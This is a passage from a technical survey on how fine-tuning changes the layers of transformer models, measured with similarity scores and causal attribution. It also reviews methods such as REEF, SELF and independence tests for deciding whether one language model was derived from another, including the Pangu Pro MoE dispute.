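Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT for three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), finding answers to questions in a passage (SQuAD), and dependency parsing, which identifies the grammatical links between words in a sentence. They used RSA to compare each layer before and after fine-tuning, based on the cosine similarities between the representations of 5,000 Wikipedia tokens. They pre-trained BERT three times and averaged the results to avoid relying on a single pre-trained model.

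RSA shows where fine-tuning changed the activations, but not whether those changes were necessary for the task. To test this, one experiment froze the bottom layers at their base weights and fine-tuned only the rest. A separate experiment removed the top layers and fine-tuned those that remained.

| Task | Where the activations leave the base | Freezing from the bottom up hurts once | Layers a shortened model needs |
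|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Mostly at the output layer (similarity still 0.84 one layer below) | Even the last two layers are frozen | 3 |
| SQuAD | After layer 7 | Three or fewer layers can still change | 5 |
| Parsing | From layers 4 and 5 | Fewer layers are frozen than for the other tasks | More than the other tasks |

All three tests rank the tasks in the same order. The MNLI row also shows that fine-tuning does not necessarily change activations in the layers where a model could solve the task. Three layers were enough for MNLI, yet the full model changed mostly in its top layers. Merchant and colleagues suggest that optimisation may be part of the reason, because gradients can weaken as they pass back from the output to the early layers.

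The MNLI and SQuAD models differed much more from the base model when the probe inputs came from the fine-tuning task than when they were Wikipedia sentences. A similarity profile measured on general text can therefore understate how much fine-tuning changed the model's representations of task inputs.

Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, used CKA to extend the comparison to twelve tasks and three successors of BERT. In almost all the fine-tuned RoBERTa and ALBERT models, the layers formed an early group and a late group, with high similarity within each group and low similarity between them. In a 24-layer ALBERT, the split came after about layer 10. Only the early group resembled any of the base model's layers.

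The third model, ELECTRA, mostly lacked this pattern. Phang and colleagues suggest that its pre-training task may be responsible. ELECTRA learns to spot words that have been replaced, whereas RoBERTa and ALBERT learn to fill in missing words.

*A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) found a milder change. The spatial arrangement of each layer before fine-tuning had a correlation above 0.5 with its arrangement afterward, even in the higher layers. The difference may be partly because Phang and colleagues used only the classification token, which fine-tuning is likely to change most because it feeds the final prediction.

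### Vision transformers

Fine-tuning can make two differently trained image models more alike. *Objectives Matter* (2023) used CKA to compare a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of an image, with DINO, which learns to represent different views of an image similarly. After fine-tuning, MAE became very similar to DINO as it was before fine-tuning, and remained similar to the fine-tuned DINO. A plausible explanation is that DINO's pre-training had already produced much of what the new task required, so MAE had to change more.

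The kind of layer also affects the profile. Fine-tuning made the attention layers of MAE and MoCo-V3, which is trained similarly to DINO, much more alike. But in the first fully connected layer of each block, similarity rose in the early and middle blocks and fell in the later ones. A single score per block could hide such opposite trends.

*Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) took vision transformers of the same size, pre-trained on different datasets, and fine-tuned them on ImageNet-R. Deeper layers generally changed more, but the models pre-trained on the two web-scale collections, LAION-2B and OpenAI's internal dataset, also changed a great deal in their early layers.

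These models also showed a sharp change in the middle of the network, in the second fully connected layer of the sixth block. The layer just before it showed no such change, which suggests that the second layer's own weights were responsible, but the second layer could also have amplified a small difference in its input that CKA barely registers.

### A larger drop in the last tenth of layers

The most recent layer-by-layer profile comes from Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fully fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on two datasets each for sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They computed CKA between each layer's token activations before and after fine-tuning.

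In every model and task, fine-tuning changed roughly the last tenth of the layers the most, with CKA there at about 0.7 to 0.9. That is the last one or two of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers and the last three or four of Llama-2-7B's 32. All four models are small by 2026 standards, and the largest dates from 2023, so the result may not hold for the biggest current models.

Li and colleagues also passed each layer's activations directly to the output head, a technique called the logit lens, to see how well the task's answer could be read from that layer. Fine-tuning made the answer easier to read mainly in the later layers. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning leaves the model's core abilities alone. But the logit lens works poorly on early layers even in the base model, so it could easily miss an early change.

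### Why a changed output doesn't mean a changed layer

A layer's output depends on its weights and its input, which the earlier layers compute. If fine-tuning changed only the weights of layer 5, the outputs of layers 6 to 20 would usually change as well. A low similarity score at layer 20 therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning changed that layer's weights.

ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so fine-tuning changes every layer's weights identically. Yet Phang and colleagues found that the representations in its early layers still resembled those of the base model after fine-tuning, while those in its late layers did not. This difference must come from how the same weight update acts on different inputs and builds up with depth, not from larger weight changes in the late layers.

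A small example shows how large the effect can be. Let a = (1, 1, −1, −1), b = (1, −1, 1, −1) and c = (1, −1, −1, 1) be three uncorrelated patterns of activity across four inputs. Each layer has two neurons. In layer 1, the strong neuron follows pattern a, and fine-tuning changes the weak neuron's pattern from b to c. Fine-tuning doesn't change layer 2's weights, so in both models layer 2 copies the strong neuron's activity and multiplies the weak neuron's activity by ten.

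| Layer | Base model | Derived model | Weights changed? | CKA | CKA when both layers get the base's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10a, b | 10a, c | Yes | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| 2 | 10a, 10b | 10a, 10c | No | 0.5 | 1 |

Fine-tuning changed layer 1, but the ordinary profile shows the change at layer 2. Layer 1 scores almost 1 because CKA gives little weight to its weak neuron, so the difference first appears in layer 2's score. The last column correctly shows no change in layer 2, but it still misses the change in layer 1. Since the two models share a base, the analyst can subtract one model's output from the other's instead of using CKA. For layer 1, the difference is 14% of the size of the base's output.

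The ordinary similarity score can also miss changes that fine-tuning makes to a layer. If fine-tuning doubles the output of a neuron in layer 1 and halves the layer 2 weights applied to it, the output of layer 2 stays the same. The score for layer 2 is then 1, although training changed both layers.

### Feeding both layers the same input

The last column of the table uses the remedy for inherited changes. Let f be a layer of the base and f′ the same layer of the derived model, and let h and h′ be the activations that reach them. The total change in the layer's output splits exactly into two parts:

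f′(h′) − f(h) = [f′(h) − f(h)] + [f′(h′) − f′(h)]

The first bracket is the layer's own change, measured on the base model's activations. The second is the change it inherits through its input. For a transformer, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the base model on the probe inputs and save the activations that enter each block.
2. Feed the saved activations to the matching block of the derived model, with the same token positions and attention mask.
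3. Subtract the base block's output from the result, and divide the size of the difference by the size of the base block's output.
4. Repeat with activations saved from the derived model, feeding them to both blocks.

For a single weight matrix, this gives the ratio ‖ΔWX‖ / ‖WX‖ from the comparison of weights.

If the network has residual connections, it's better in step 3 to compare the blocks' contributions before they are added to the incoming activations. A block's output includes those activations, so it resembles the input even if the block has changed completely. Suppose the block's contribution is a tenth of the size of the incoming activations and at right angles to them. Replacing it with an unrelated contribution of the same size changes the block's output by only about 14%, but it changes the contribution itself by 141%.

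Comparing each layer on both models' activations matters because fine-tuning can change layers in ways that depend on each other. An early layer may start to produce a new signal that a later layer starts to use. The later layer then looks unchanged on the base model's activations, which lack the signal, but its change shows up on the fine-tuned model's activations. If the two comparisons give very different results, the layer's change depends on changes elsewhere in the network, and no single number describes it well.

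### Is the change mostly in the late layers?

Similarity to the base model can fall with depth just because later layers inherit the changes made in earlier ones. Suppose each of 12 layers adds an independent change of the same size, and later layers neither shrink nor amplify it. The squared distance from the base model is then 12 times as large at layer 12 as at layer 1, even though training changed every layer equally.

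The profiles that Li and colleagues found are too steep for this explanation alone. With equal changes at every layer, about nine tenths of the final squared distance would already be present nine tenths of the way up the network. A sharp drop after that point suggests that the last layers either changed more or amplify earlier changes, but the ordinary CKA profile can't show which.

Weight comparisons provide some evidence that training changes more of the network than activation profiles suggest. The reinforcement-learning updates described earlier were spread over nearly all layers. However, sparsity doesn't measure how large the changes were, and those models were trained differently from the ones above.

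Fine-tuning can also change earlier layers. Fine-tuning BERT on dependency parsing changed its activations starting at layers 4 and 5 of 12, and the freezing test confirmed that parsing required changes to more layers than the other tasks did. Merchant and colleagues suggest that working out a sentence's tree structure may take several layers. The parsing model was also trained for 20 passes over its data, compared with only a few in the standard recipe, so repetition may have contributed. Image models pre-trained on LAION-2B and OpenAI's dataset also changed in their early layers.

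The evidence is mixed on whether fine-tuning on a more distant domain causes deeper or larger changes. *Diagnosing Transformers* (2023) fine-tuned five language models to classify clinical text. On average across layers, Clinical BioBERT changed least and TNLR changed most, which the paper attributes to how close each model's pre-training data was to the task. But distance between domains can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary BERT, pre-trained on books and Wikipedia, changed only moderately, about as much as PubMedBERT, which was pre-trained on biomedical text.

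Most of these training runs were also short. Phang and colleagues trained for up to 10,000 steps of four examples each, or 40,000 examples. Li and colleagues made one to three passes over at most 36,000 examples. These results are weak evidence about continued pre-training on billions of tokens, which gives early layers far more time to change.

A reasonable first guess is that brief fine-tuning on a classification or question-answering task changes a language model mostly in its later layers. For parsing, some image models and long training, an analyst should check all the layers.

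### Do the layers that change most matter most?

Li and colleagues set out to test whether the layers that change most are also the ones responsible for performance on the task. They used edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates how much each connection inside a model contributes to the right answer. A connection, or edge, runs from the output of one component, such as an attention head, to the input of a later one. The test had four steps:

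1. Make a corrupted copy x′ of each input x by hiding what the task depends on. For sentiment they masked the words that carried it, for question answering the answer in the passage, and for translation the whole English sentence.
2. Measure the model's confidence L as the gap between its score for the right answer and its score for the best wrong one.
3. Estimate how much L would change if the corrupted signal passed along each edge from u to v. The estimate multiplies the change in activation by the gradient of L at v, averages over the inputs and drops the sign: S = |E⟨∇L, a(x) − a(x′)⟩|.
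4. Keep the 400 edges with the highest scores, add up their scores in each layer and compare the result with how much the layer changed.

The fourth step was to plot the scores next to the change in each layer's attention patterns, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the attention weights of the base and fine-tuned models.

The important edges were concentrated in relatively few layers, and many layers contributed little or nothing. On a scale from 0 (everything in one layer) to 1 (an even spread), the spread of importance ranged from 0.40 to 0.74 and was consistently lower than the spread of attention changes. The layers whose attention changed most were often not the ones with the most important edges.

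Because EAP relies on an approximation, Li and colleagues checked the chosen edges by replacing their signals with those from the corrupted input. Across 12 combinations of model and task, this reduced performance by 79% to 86%. Replacing the signals of 400 random edges also caused a large reduction, of 44% to 67%. The chosen edges had a larger effect in every combination, by 13 to 38 percentage points. In a separate check, keeping only the top 400 edges preserved at least 90% of the original performance.

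The ranking also stayed reasonably stable when the inputs were corrupted differently. In GPT-2 Small, using other words in place of the mask gave edge scores that correlated at 0.71 to 0.72 with the originals.

Li and colleagues conclude that the size of a change is only weakly correlated with causal importance. They give no correlation coefficient, so the claim rests on comparing the plots. It fits an earlier result from Phang and colleagues, who skipped layers of fine-tuned RoBERTa models without retraining. Skipping the first layer alone seriously hurt performance on several tasks, although the early layers had changed little. Skipping several late layers often had almost no effect on performance. In a model fine-tuned to classify Yelp reviews, removing the top four layers lowered accuracy only from 96.1% to 95.5%.

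Neither test shows whether the *changes* in a layer matter. A layer may be essential because of what it learned in pre-training, and EAP, applied to the fine-tuned model, would rate it as important even if fine-tuning never changed it. A more direct test would restore the base model's weights in one layer of the fine-tuned model and measure how much performance on the new task falls. Merchant and colleagues' freezing test comes closer to this, but it measures whether the model can learn the task without changing certain layers, and other layers may compensate.

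Phang and colleagues also found that, at every depth, a new output layer trained on the base model's activations did far worse than one trained on the fine-tuned model's activations. Performance on the task therefore depended on what fine-tuning had changed, even though the model could do without some of the layers that changed most.

The vision transformers show how hard it is to trace an outcome to a conspicuous change. The sixth block's second fully connected layer changed sharply in models that lost robustness, but freezing it during fine-tuning didn't help. For the model pre-trained on LAION-2B, freezing the layer made the robustness score fall further, from −38.1 to −50.1.

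### Does drift predict gains or forgetting?

Drift, the distance activations have moved from the base model, is a poor guide to how much a model has improved on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues compared language models that had reached similar accuracy on a new task through reinforcement learning and through supervised fine-tuning. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, the reinforcement-learning models had a CKNNA similarity of 0.94 with the base, while the supervised models had 0.56. The paper reports one score per model, so the comparison doesn't show which layers of the supervised models drifted.

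Drift can instead reflect how much of the task the base model could already do. In *SliceFine*, Kowsher, Polat and colleagues (2025) trained only a few rows or columns of each weight matrix at a time and froze the rest. They compared the layers before and after training at ranks 1, 3, 5 and 7, where rank is the number of rows or columns trained at a time.

| Task | CKA with the base as rank rises | Accuracy |
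|---|---|---|
| MRPC and QQP (is one sentence a paraphrase of another?) | Stays high, even in the final layer | Already high at rank 1 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) and CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | Falls, especially in the upper layers | Improves with higher rank |

Kowsher and colleagues had trained the base model on MRPC before the comparison began, so it could already recognise paraphrases and had little left to learn for MRPC or the closely related QQP. The small changes on these two tasks therefore don't show that paraphrase tasks in general need little change. The growing drift on SST-2 and CoLA is more informative, because the base had not already been trained on a similar task.

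The link between drift and forgetting is stronger but still only moderate. In the comparison by Shenfeld and colleagues, the supervised models drifted more and forgot more. The team also measured the relation across many runs of a small network that had learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing and was then fine-tuned on the digits alone. The change in its activations explained 52% to 55% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothing, far less than the 96% mentioned earlier for the divergence between its outputs before and after fine-tuning.

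Activation change did no better than the best measures of weight change, which reached 58%. It fell short because the same amount of activation change could go with different amounts of forgetting, depending on the training method. Activation change was measured using plain distances between activations, so these results don't show how well CKA or Procrustes distance would do.

Drift can also leave the base model's knowledge largely intact. Merchant and colleagues trained small classifiers to read eight kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from BERT's activations. Fine-tuning lowered F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, by at most 2.9 points for any of the eight. The drop was between 6 and 41 points when they used a randomly initialised BERT instead. The fine-tuned models therefore still contained the information, although they may not have used it.

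Forgetting may depend more on which components change than on how far the activations move. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one task usually made a model worse at a different kind of task, and the drop was larger when the two tasks shared more of their top 400 edges. In GPT-2 Small, the correlation was 0.5. They then froze the components that two tasks shared and fine-tuned the rest of the model on one of the tasks. In all nine combinations they tried, with Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-0.5B, the model did 2% to 84% better on the other task than after ordinary fine-tuning.

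Freezing the shared components is an intervention, so it gives stronger evidence than a correlation with drift. But freezing any part of a model limits how much the model can change, which could reduce forgetting by itself. Li and colleagues report no control that froze the same number of unshared components, and they don't say how much freezing hurt performance on the task being trained.

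## Testing whether one model was derived from another

In the comparisons so far, the base model was known. Sometimes it is unknown, for example when a company presents a model as its own work but others suspect that it started from someone else's weights. Identifying the base model can help determine whether a licence applies, and it helps auditors trace where a public model came from.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, classify a suspect model as either derived from a given base model or independent of it. A derived model is one made from the base by further training or by quantization (storing the weights at lower precision), and an independent model is one that was trained from scratch. Other methods also count pruned and merged models as derived.

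A test can wrongly label an independent model as derived, or a derived model as independent. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, call these errors false matches and false misses. Any method that produces a score needs a threshold, and a stricter threshold gives fewer false matches but more false misses. To measure how often a method produces false matches, an analyst has to run it on many models known to be independent, which is how Hu and colleagues set their threshold. Their method needs no access to the suspect model's weights or activations. They search for prompts where the base model gives two tokens nearly equal probability, then check whether the suspect model favors the same token. The methods below need the weights or activations of both models.

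### REEF

In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) run both models on 200 inputs from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods, and compute linear CKA between the two models' layers. A high score counts as evidence of derivation. The method requires no training.

With Llama-2-7B as the base, the average similarity over all pairs of layers was 0.9585 for derived models and 0.2361 for unrelated ones such as Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B. Layer 18 alone separated the two groups just as clearly, at 0.9973 and 0.2223, so most of the later tests used only that layer. OpenLLaMA and Amber, which have the Llama architecture but different training data, also scored low, so a shared architecture is not enough for a high score. A version of Llama-2-7B pruned to 1.3 billion parameters, with layers half as wide, still scored 0.9368 before any retraining.

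The most striking results come from models with a lot of further training. The table compares REEF with two weight-based scores from an earlier method, HuRef. The first flattens all of each model's weights into a vector and takes the cosine between the two vectors. The second compares products of weight matrices from the last two layers.

| Model derived from Llama-2-7B | Tokens of further training | HuRef, flattened weights | HuRef, matrix products | REEF |
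|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 370 million | 0.9985 | 0.9949 | 0.9985 |
| WizardMath-7B | 1.8 billion | 0.0250 | 0.9994 | 0.9979 |
| Chinese-Llama-2-7B | 13 billion | 0.0127 | 0.4996 | 0.9974 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 500 billion | 0.0105 | 0.2550 | 0.9947 |
| Llemma-7B | 700 billion | 0.0098 | 0.2257 | 0.9962 |

Llemma's additional training used about a third as many tokens as Llama-2's original training, but its REEF score barely changed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that activations identify a model's origin more reliably than weights do.

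The WizardMath row suggests that the cosine can be low even when the weights have changed little. A cosine of 0.025 would require an update about 40 times as large as the original weights, but the matrix products give 0.9994 for the same model. The low cosine more likely comes from flattening the weights into one vector. If a developer adds one token to the vocabulary, the embedding table gains a row, and every weight after it in the vector is compared with the wrong weight. Comparing one matrix at a time avoids this error.

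### How far REEF's claims hold

REEF's scores depend heavily on the probe inputs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues report a gap of about 0.8 between derived and unrelated models on TruthfulQA, but about 0.5 on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated hate speech, so they recommend TruthfulQA. In *SELF*, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) repeated the test at layer 18 with Llama-2-7B and seven unrelated models, using 200 inputs from each of five datasets.

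| Probe inputs | Lowest score of an unrelated model | Highest score of an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.1942 | 0.2437 |
| ConfAIde | 0.2308 | 0.2723 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.4307 | 0.5150 |
| ToxiGen | 0.4716 | 0.6358 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.5945 | 0.6783 |

Zhang, Xu and Zheng see a severe false-positive problem here, but the number of false positives depends on the threshold. Of the 35 scores, 15 are above 0.5 and none is above 0.8, so a threshold of 0.8 would have cleared every unrelated model in this test. The greater risk is that someone chooses a threshold on one dataset and applies it to another, or that an accuser tries several datasets and reports only the one with the highest score.

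CKA is biased upward when there are few inputs, which accounts for part of an unrelated model's score. Consistent with this, REEF's scores for unrelated models fell as the number of TruthfulQA inputs grew, then settled below 0.2. Shuffling the inputs corrects for this bias, but a test of ancestry should also include a comparison with the scores of independently trained models on the same inputs.

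Three further claims in *REEF* need correcting or qualifying. Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe their theorem as covering "column-wise scaling", but the formula multiplies the whole representation by a single positive number. Their experiment also used a single factor, 0.8. CKA changes when columns are scaled by different factors, as the toy matrices X and Y showed.

The second claim concerns distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the outputs of another. FuseLLM-7B started from Llama-2-7B and was trained on the combined output probabilities of Llama-2-7B, OpenLLaMA and MPT-7B. It scored 0.9996 with Llama-2-7B, 0.6713 with OpenLLaMA and 0.6200 with MPT-7B. Zhang, Liu and colleagues count all three as correct identifications. But a threshold low enough to include 0.62 would also have flagged five of the 35 unrelated comparisons above.

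The score for MPT-7B is also hard to reconcile with the others. CKA is the cosine of an angle between two centred Gram matrices, and such angles obey the triangle inequality:

1. A score of 0.9996 puts FuseLLM 1.6 degrees from Llama-2-7B.
2. On TruthfulQA, Zhang, Xu and Zheng measured 0.2111 between Llama-2-7B and MPT-7B, which is 77.8 degrees.
3. FuseLLM and MPT-7B must then be at least 76.2 degrees apart, so their CKA can be at most 0.24.

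A score of 0.62 is possible only if that comparison used other inputs, layers or settings. It is weak evidence that CKA detects distillation.

The third claim is that REEF recognises the sources of FuseChat-7B, a chat model that also combines the outputs of several larger models. The three scores are 0.9278, 0.9701 and 0.9991. The same scores appear in the same order for three pruned versions of Llama-2-7B. Two separate sets of comparisons are unlikely to match to four decimal places, so one set is probably a copying error. The duplicates remained after peer review. Until someone reruns the comparison, the FuseChat scores should not count as evidence.

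The merged model EvoLLM-JP-7B is a weighted combination of three models, and REEF gave it similarity scores of 0.9374 to 0.9635 with them. All three are fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, so any model from that family might score about as high. The result shows that REEF can detect which family a merged model comes from, but not that it can identify the specific models that were combined.

### Fingerprints taken from the weights

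Weights can differ between two models that compute the same function, so weight-based methods look for quantities that such differences leave alone. HuRef and SELF both start from the attention layers. In attention, each token produces a query and a key, and the match between one token's query and another's key determines how strongly the second token influences the first. With W_Q and W_K as the query and key matrices, this match depends only on the product W_QW_Kᵀ. An invertible matrix C can therefore change both matrices without any effect on attention:

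(W_QC)(W_KC⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_QCC⁻¹W_Kᵀ = W_QW_Kᵀ

Reordering the model's internal axes with a permutation P still changes the product W_QW_Kᵀ into PW_QW_KᵀPᵀ. HuRef cancels P by multiplying the product by the token embeddings E on the left and Eᵀ on the right. The reordering also changes E into EPᵀ, and since PᵀP = I, the table EW_QW_KᵀEᵀ stays the same. HuRef builds three such tables per layer from different weight matrices, each with an entry for every pair of chosen tokens, and compares two models' tables by cosine similarity.

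An accuser can influence the result by choosing the tokens. Zhang, Xu and Zheng searched for tokens that would make the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B look like Llama-2-7B. After 100 rounds of changing the tokens at random and selecting among them, the similarity rose from 28% to 95%. A neutral party should therefore choose the inputs for HuRef, and for REEF as well, before anyone sees a score.

SELF uses no inputs. It compares the singular values of W_QW_Kᵀ and the eigenvalues of the smaller matrix W_QᵀW_K in attention layers, all of which are unaffected by P and C. Zhang, Xu and Zheng take the 256 largest of each in the first eight layers and scale each list to unit length. The distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between their lists, and a distance below 24 counts as derivation.

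| Model compared with Llama-2-7B | SELF distance |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.8 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 12.7 |
| Llemma-7B | 12.7 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, before retraining | 23.3 |
| Mistral-7B (unrelated) | 34.5 |
| MPT-7B (unrelated) | 44.6 |
| OPT-6.7B (unrelated) | 108.4 |

SELF detects that Llemma is a derived model, which HuRef's matrix products did not. Long training had therefore not erased the evidence in the weights. How well derived and unrelated models can be separated depends heavily on which layers are compared. In the first eight layers, every unrelated model was further from its base than every derived one, by at least 11.3, but in the last eight the two groups overlapped by 10.3. This fits the finding that fine-tuning tends to change late layers most.

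The evidence for a threshold of 24 is weaker than the clean gap suggests. Zhang, Xu and Zheng chose it partly because it gave the highest accuracy on LeafBench, the benchmark on which they then compared SELF with other methods. Any threshold from 22 to 26 would have kept accuracy above 99%, so this probably had little effect on the comparison. The choice of unrelated models is a bigger concern. The ten models have diverse designs, which makes them easy to tell apart, since their singular values could differ just because the models differ in size and training. SELF also discards the singular vectors, so two unrelated matrices can have identical fingerprints. The hard case is a pair of models with the same architecture, data and training recipe but different random initializations.

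AWM, a 2025 method, keeps more of the information in the matrices. According to Liu and colleagues, it first aligns blocks of the two models' weights, such as the embeddings and the query and key matrices, and then measures how similar the aligned blocks are. Alignment finds the best available match even between unrelated matrices, so this approach also needs a baseline from independent models.

### What a 1% false-positive rate means

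LeafBench contains 65 models from seven families, whose base models have 1.1 to 14 billion parameters. Zhang, Xu and Zheng used it to measure what share of derived models each method detects at a threshold that flags 1% of unrelated models.

| Method | Derived models found at 1% false positives | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HuRef, matrix products | 88.8% | 98.3% |
| REEF | 62.7% | 89.4% |
| SELF | 97.9% | 99.6% |

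REEF does much worse here than in its original tests, possibly because a single threshold has to serve seven base models, while the original tests mostly used one. The comparison comes from the paper that introduced SELF, so an independent rerun would be worthwhile. All three methods missed a model that contains only a small share of TinyLlama's weights, which suggests that a merge can dilute a source until these methods no longer detect it.

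Even a 1% false-positive rate can produce many false accusations, because most models on a public repository do not come from any given base model. Suppose an analyst tests 1,000 models, 20 of which come from the base. REEF would correctly flag about 13 and wrongly flag about 10. SELF would correctly flag nearly all 20 but would also wrongly flag about 10, a third of the models it flags. A score that passes such a threshold is a reason to investigate further. For an accusation, the false-positive rate should be far below 1%, and estimating a rate that low directly would take thousands of independent models.

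### Independence tests

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) avoids this problem by calculating the false-positive rate instead of estimating it from examples. Its null hypothesis is that the two models' weights are statistically independent, treating only the starting weights as random. Two models trained on the same data from different random starting weights therefore count as independent, and so do two models linked only by distillation.

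The test relies on the numbering of the neurons, which CKA ignores and which a derived model inherits from its base. For a feed-forward layer with h hidden neurons, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take the weights leading into each hidden neuron, which gives h rows per model.
2. Compute the cosine between every row of one model and every row of the other.
3. Find the one-to-one matching π of rows with the highest total similarity.
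4. Compute the Spearman correlation between each neuron's number i and the number of its match, r = 1 − 6Σᵢ(π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1)).
5. Convert r to a p-value under the null hypothesis.

If every neuron matches the one with the same number, r is 1. In a layer of four neurons, swapping the first two lowers r to 0.8. If the models are independent, every matching is equally likely and r is close to zero. Llama-2-7B has 11,008 hidden neurons in each of these layers, so chance rarely moves r more than about 0.02 from zero. An r of 0.05 would be more than five standard deviations from zero, so the test works even when most neurons no longer match the one with the same number.

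The p-values are exact because of a symmetry in training. Standard random initialization treats all the hidden neurons in a layer alike, and so do the usual training algorithms. Reordering the neurons before training would have produced the same model with its neurons in the new order. Every reordering of the trained model was therefore equally likely, so the test can compare the model with reordered copies of itself without any retraining. Only one of the two models has to meet these conditions, so a developer can rely on the test without trusting whoever made the suspect model.

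The test is also stronger for deeper networks. Each layer has its own numbering, so the p-values from different layers are independent under the null hypothesis and can be combined with Fisher's method. This method sums −2 ln p over all L layers and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom. For example, 32 layers with an unremarkable p-value of 0.1 each give a combined p-value of less than 2 in 100 million.

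Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues applied the test to all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture. The test identified all 69 related pairs. The table shows some comparisons with Llama-2-7B and the difference between the models' output probabilities on a logarithmic scale, where a lower number means more similar outputs.

| Model | Relation to Llama-2-7B | Difference in outputs (log) | p-value from weights |
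|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Independent | −11.10 | 0.60 |
| Amber | Independent | −10.69 | 0.36 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | Independent | −8.38 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | Derived | −10.87 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| CodeLlama-7B | Derived | −10.62 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma-7B | Derived | −10.24 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

CodeLlama's outputs differ more from Llama-2-7B's than those of two independent models do, but its weights clearly show that it was derived from Llama-2-7B. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, is related to Llama-2-70B.

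Plain weight distance is useful within the same framework. Earlier researchers had rejected it because some derived models were further from their base than independent models were. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues compared each distance with the distances after 99 random reorderings of one model's neurons, and this distinguished related pairs from independent ones. They prefer the matching test because 99 reorderings cannot give a p-value below 0.01.

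They also tested the hard case that SELF's tests left out by training two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models on the same data, changing only the random initialization and the order of the data. At four points in training, the p-values from the matching test on weights ranged from 0.64 to 0.82, so the test raised no false alarm. This is a single pair of models, trained on at most 18 billion tokens, but this version of the test already has a mathematical limit on its false-alarm rate.

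### Finding the layers that two models share

The exact test requires that the two models have the same architecture and keep the original numbering of neurons. Pruning can break both conditions, and someone disguising a copy can change its weights without changing its outputs. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues therefore devised a second test that does not rely on the original numbering. In many language models, each hidden neuron has two sets of incoming weights, called the gate and up projections, and the layer multiplies their outputs together. The test matches the neurons of the two models once by their gate activations and once by their up activations. If the models are related, the two matchings should agree, because any reordering has to move both sets of a neuron's weights together.

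This version does not give exact p-values, because two independent models might contain some neurons with the same function, and those neurons could match on both halves. In the comparison of GPT-2 models described earlier, about 4% of the small model's neurons were of this kind. If 4% of 11,008 neurons matched on both halves, r would be about 0.04, giving a p-value near 1 in 75,000. In practice, the results for the 141 independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as exact p-values would be. For the two OLMo models, one of the four values was 0.027, which is not unusual among four results but would be worth checking on more models.

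The second test can compare any layer of one model with any layer of another, so it can trace the parts of a pruned model back to the original. Meta has said that it made Llama-3.2-3B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues compared each of the larger model's 32 blocks with each of the smaller model's 28, for a total of 896 pairs. They counted a pair as a match if its p-value was below 0.0001. If the values behaved like true p-values, this threshold would produce an average of about 0.09 false matches across all the pairs. The matches showed which blocks Meta had probably kept. Within the first block, pruning had reduced the number of hidden neurons from 14,336 to 8,192, and the remaining neurons came from throughout the original layer.

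The test on weights can also suggest which individual matrices two models share. StripedHyena-Nous-7B combines attention with another type of layer, and its developers took some of its layers from Mistral-7B. Testing each matrix separately suggested that the two models share the embeddings and some of the attention matrices.

A tiny p-value doesn't show which model came first or whether both came from a third. Because the test concerns the random starting weights, two models trained separately from the same starting weights could also produce a tiny p-value, although neither came from the other. The effect of those weights may last through training, since Tong (2026) reports in *SeedPrints* that starting weights alone leave a persistent mark on a language model. Determining which model was derived from the other requires other evidence, such as release dates and training records.

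### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its language model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many alternative feed-forward blocks (the experts) and uses only a few of them for each token. HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen by turning copies of its feed-forward layers into experts and then continuing training.

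Liu and colleagues describe the evidence as a comparison of statistics for the query, key, value and output matrices of attention across layers. The statistic was the standard deviation of the entries in each matrix, which gives one number per layer for each type of matrix. The score is the correlation between the two models' sequences of numbers. HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between Pangu and Qwen, well above those for the other models in its comparison.

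Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation within days. It said it had developed and trained the model on Huawei's own Ascend chips, not built it by further training another company's model. It acknowledged that some of the code drew on open-source projects and said it had followed their licences. A reply on GitHub in the name of the Pangu team criticized the method, reporting correlations above 0.8 for other pairs of models that nobody had accused of copying.

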